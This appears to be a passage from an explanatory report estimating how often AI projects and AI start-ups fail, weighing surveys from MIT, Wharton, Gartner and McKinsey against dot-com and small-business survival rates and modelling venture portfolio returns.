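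Challapally and colleagues acknowledged that their percentages were only "directionally accurate" and that six months might be too short to judge a complex system. They may still be right about why trials stall. In interviews, users complained that specialized tools didn't fit their work and didn't learn from corrections, and a lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on such a tool preferred ChatGPT.

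In a survey of more than 800 American business leaders by Wharton Human-AI Research, also published in 2025, three in four of those evaluating their AI investments reported positive returns, according to CFO Dive. This appears to contradict the MIT report, but the MIT figure counts organizations that never tried as failures. The Wharton figure also probably leaves out many companies that gave up, since a company that has quietly stopped using an AI tool is unlikely to be evaluating it.

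### Gartner's forecast for AI agents

Gartner expected companies to cancel agent projects because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. It gave no calculation for this forecast. The only survey in the announcement polled 3,412 people at a webinar on how much their organizations had invested in agents, not on whether they had canceled any projects.

The forecast is plausible, partly because companies use the term "AI agent" loosely. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling AI agents had real ones, and that the others had renamed chatbots and older automation software. Customers may well cancel those renamed products, which would be weak evidence about real agents. Gartner also argued that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough to pursue complex goals on their own, but coding agents have since become some of the best-selling AI products.

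More than a year after Gartner forecast that 40% of agentic AI projects would be cancelled by the end of 2027, DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) repeated the figure in an article on a Gartner talk in Japan. The forecast can't be fully checked for another year. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The growth at large companies doesn't contradict the forecast, because companies can cancel many agent projects while expanding others.

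The failure rate of AI projects depends heavily on the definition of failure. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 managers of IT infrastructure in late 2025, who reported that 20% of their AI projects had failed outright and 28% had fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment. The other 52% fell in between, so the failure rate is 20% or 72%, depending on whether those projects count as failures.

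Another Gartner survey, of 1,303 people in early 2026, found that "high performers" had positive returns on 81% of their AI projects (Gartner, 2026). But Gartner defined high performers partly as companies that regularly drop weak projects, which would raise the success rate of the remaining projects. TechInformed adds that Gartner did not say how large a return had to be to count as positive.

### A canceled project is not a closed start-up

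A start-up that persuades 20 companies to try its product and loses 46% of them still has about 11 customers, which may be an excellent start. A company's AI project can also succeed without helping any start-up, because the company may have bought the tool from Microsoft or built it itself.

Building software in-house has become a more serious alternative to buying it. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. For a start-up this is a lost sale, but surveys of failed projects don't count it. The MIT report found that companies succeeded about twice as often with outside partners as with tools they built themselves, but its research ended in June 2025, and coding tools have improved a lot since then.

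The infrastructure managers Gartner surveyed credited their successes mainly to fitting AI into the systems their staff already used and to support from senior executives. The first factor probably favors the established seller of X, whose product is one of those systems.

### From a yearly exit rate to a five-year forecast

A better starting point is the base rate, meaning how often similar businesses failed in the past. If a share *h* of firms exits each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Dot-coms exited at an average rate of 14% a year, so 0.86^5, or 47%, would survive five years. This is close to the 48% of launched dot-coms that were still running in 2004. At an exit rate of 20% a year, 33% would survive five years.

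By the same formula, if Gartner's 40% referred to projects already running in June 2025, companies would be canceling about 18% of them a year, which is not much faster than the dot-coms closed.

Ordinary American businesses survive about as often as the dot-coms did. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, roughly a fifth of new workplaces with employees close within a year, about half last five years, and about 35% last ten. A constant exit rate of 13% would also leave half after five years, but only 25% after ten. Real exit rates usually fall as businesses age, because the weakest close first, but the dot-coms' exit rate rose, probably because their funding ran out. A constant rate is therefore a convenient average that becomes less reliable over longer periods.

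Venture-backed companies need a different measure of failure, since their investors want them to grow large or be bought. The research firm CB Insights followed 1,119 American technology start-ups that raised their first small round of venture capital between 2008 and 2010. By 2018, about 30% had been bought or gone public, and about 1% had become worth more than $1 billion. About two-thirds had stalled, meaning they had stopped raising money without being bought or going public. Some had closed, while others may have been supporting themselves.

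No one seems to have published a comparable figure for AI start-ups. Counts of start-up shutdowns and lists of discontinued AI tools don't give an exit rate, so any estimate has to start from the rates for older businesses and adjust them.

AI companies may have a higher exit rate than the dot-coms did because customers leave AI products faster than other software, every request costs the company money, and model providers can add the same feature to their own products. However, AI companies have many more paying customers than the dot-coms had, and a very small team can now build and run a product. These factors are hard to weigh against one another, but an exit rate of 20% a year seems a reasonable guess, with a plausible range of 14% to 25%.

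| Exit rate per year | Launched products left after 3 years | Launched products left after 5 years | Pitched ideas left 5 years after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 64% | 47% | 37% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 26% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% | 19% |

The last column allows for founders who never launch, about a fifth of those in the dot-com files. Out of 100 AI product ideas that founders pitch, about 74 would fail in the middle case, with a full range of 63 to 81. The share is probably somewhat higher for original ideas than for companies, because a start-up can replace its first product and survive. These rates don't cover products from large companies, which can close a product without being in financial trouble, as OpenAI did with Atlas.

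### What could make the estimate wrong

Most AI start-ups are too young to show whether their annual exit rate is closer to 14% or 20%. After one year, 86% of firms would remain at the lower rate and 80% at the higher one, and chance alone could easily produce that six-point gap in a sample of 100 firms. After five years the gap would be 14 points, but hardly any start-ups founded after ChatGPT's release will be five years old before 2028.

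Closures are also hard to detect. Even the dot-com researchers, who checked each firm, could not trace some of them. A count of AI closures based on press coverage will miss many more, and will mostly include companies that had raised a lot of money.

The largest uncertainty is probably whether investors keep funding AI start-ups. The dot-com rate comes from years when venture funding collapsed, so 14% may be too pessimistic if AI funding doesn't collapse. If it does, a forecast based on quiet years will be much too optimistic. For example, if firms exit at 14% a year for three years, and then at 30% a year for two years after a crash, only 31% would be left after five years, compared with 47% if the rate stayed at 14%. Start-ups that live on revenue from customers would suffer less, unless those customers are also start-ups.

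### How one fact should change the estimate

The base rate applies when one knows nothing else about a start-up. Learning that a particular company has some feature should change the estimate by an amount that depends on how much more often survivors have that feature than failures do. The inputs in this example are illustrative and don't come from a study.

Suppose 40 of 100 start-ups survive for five years. Suppose also that 60% of the survivors and 30% of the failures have good early retention, meaning that most customers are still paying after some months. That is 24 of the 40 survivors and 18 of the 60 failures. Of the 42 start-ups with good retention, 24 survive, so the chance of survival rises from 40% to 57%. Of the 58 with poor retention, 16 survive, so the chance falls to 28%.

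A good demonstration would be much weaker evidence. If 90% of the 40 survivors and 85% of the 60 failures can give one, then 36 survivors and 51 failures have good demonstrations, and seeing one raises the chance of survival only from 40% to 41%. Almost any founder can now build an impressive demonstration on top of someone else's model, so it should hardly change an investor's mind.

The starting estimate still matters after new evidence. Someone who starts from a 33% chance of survival, the middle case for launched AI products, ends up at 49% after learning that retention is good. It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose fast revenue growth, like good retention, is twice as common among survivors. Treating it as separate evidence would raise the 57% to 73%. But revenue often grows quickly because customers stay, so fast growth should raise the estimate by less.

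### Why investors can accept many failures

Suppose an investor puts the same amount into 20 start-ups. Each has a 5% chance of returning 30 times the money and otherwise returns nothing. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%.

| Number of successes | Chance | What the investor gets back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | Nothing |
| One | 38% | 1.5 times the money |
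| Two or more | 26% | At least 3 times the money |

On average the investor gets back 1.5 times the money invested, even though 19 out of 20 start-ups fail. If that takes ten years, the return is only about 4% a year, which is poor for the risk. Backing 100 start-ups instead of 20 would make at least one success almost certain, but the average return would stay the same. To raise the average, the investor has to pick better companies or pay less for them.

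Real venture returns are similarly uneven. Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, examined more than 21,000 American venture financings from 2004 to 2013. About 65% returned less than investors put in, about 4% returned at least ten times their money, and only about 1.5% returned at least 20 times. A 5% chance of a thirtyfold return is therefore optimistic. If the chance were 1.5%, 20 investments would produce at least one success only 26% of the time.

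Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, has data on about 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014. About 6% of them produced roughly 60% of the total returns. The venture capitalist Chris Dixon reported from this data that the best funds lost money on more of their investments than good funds did, but made up for it with larger successes. This agrees with what Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found for experienced investors in hot markets.

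An investor who backs 20 AI start-ups, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of at least one success if the results are independent. The results are not independent. The start-ups may buy from the same model providers, sell to the same customers and need new funding at the same time. Suppose the market is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and each start-up has a 10% chance of success in a good market and no chance in a bad one. Each start-up's overall chance is still 5%, but the investor's chance of at least one success falls to 44%.
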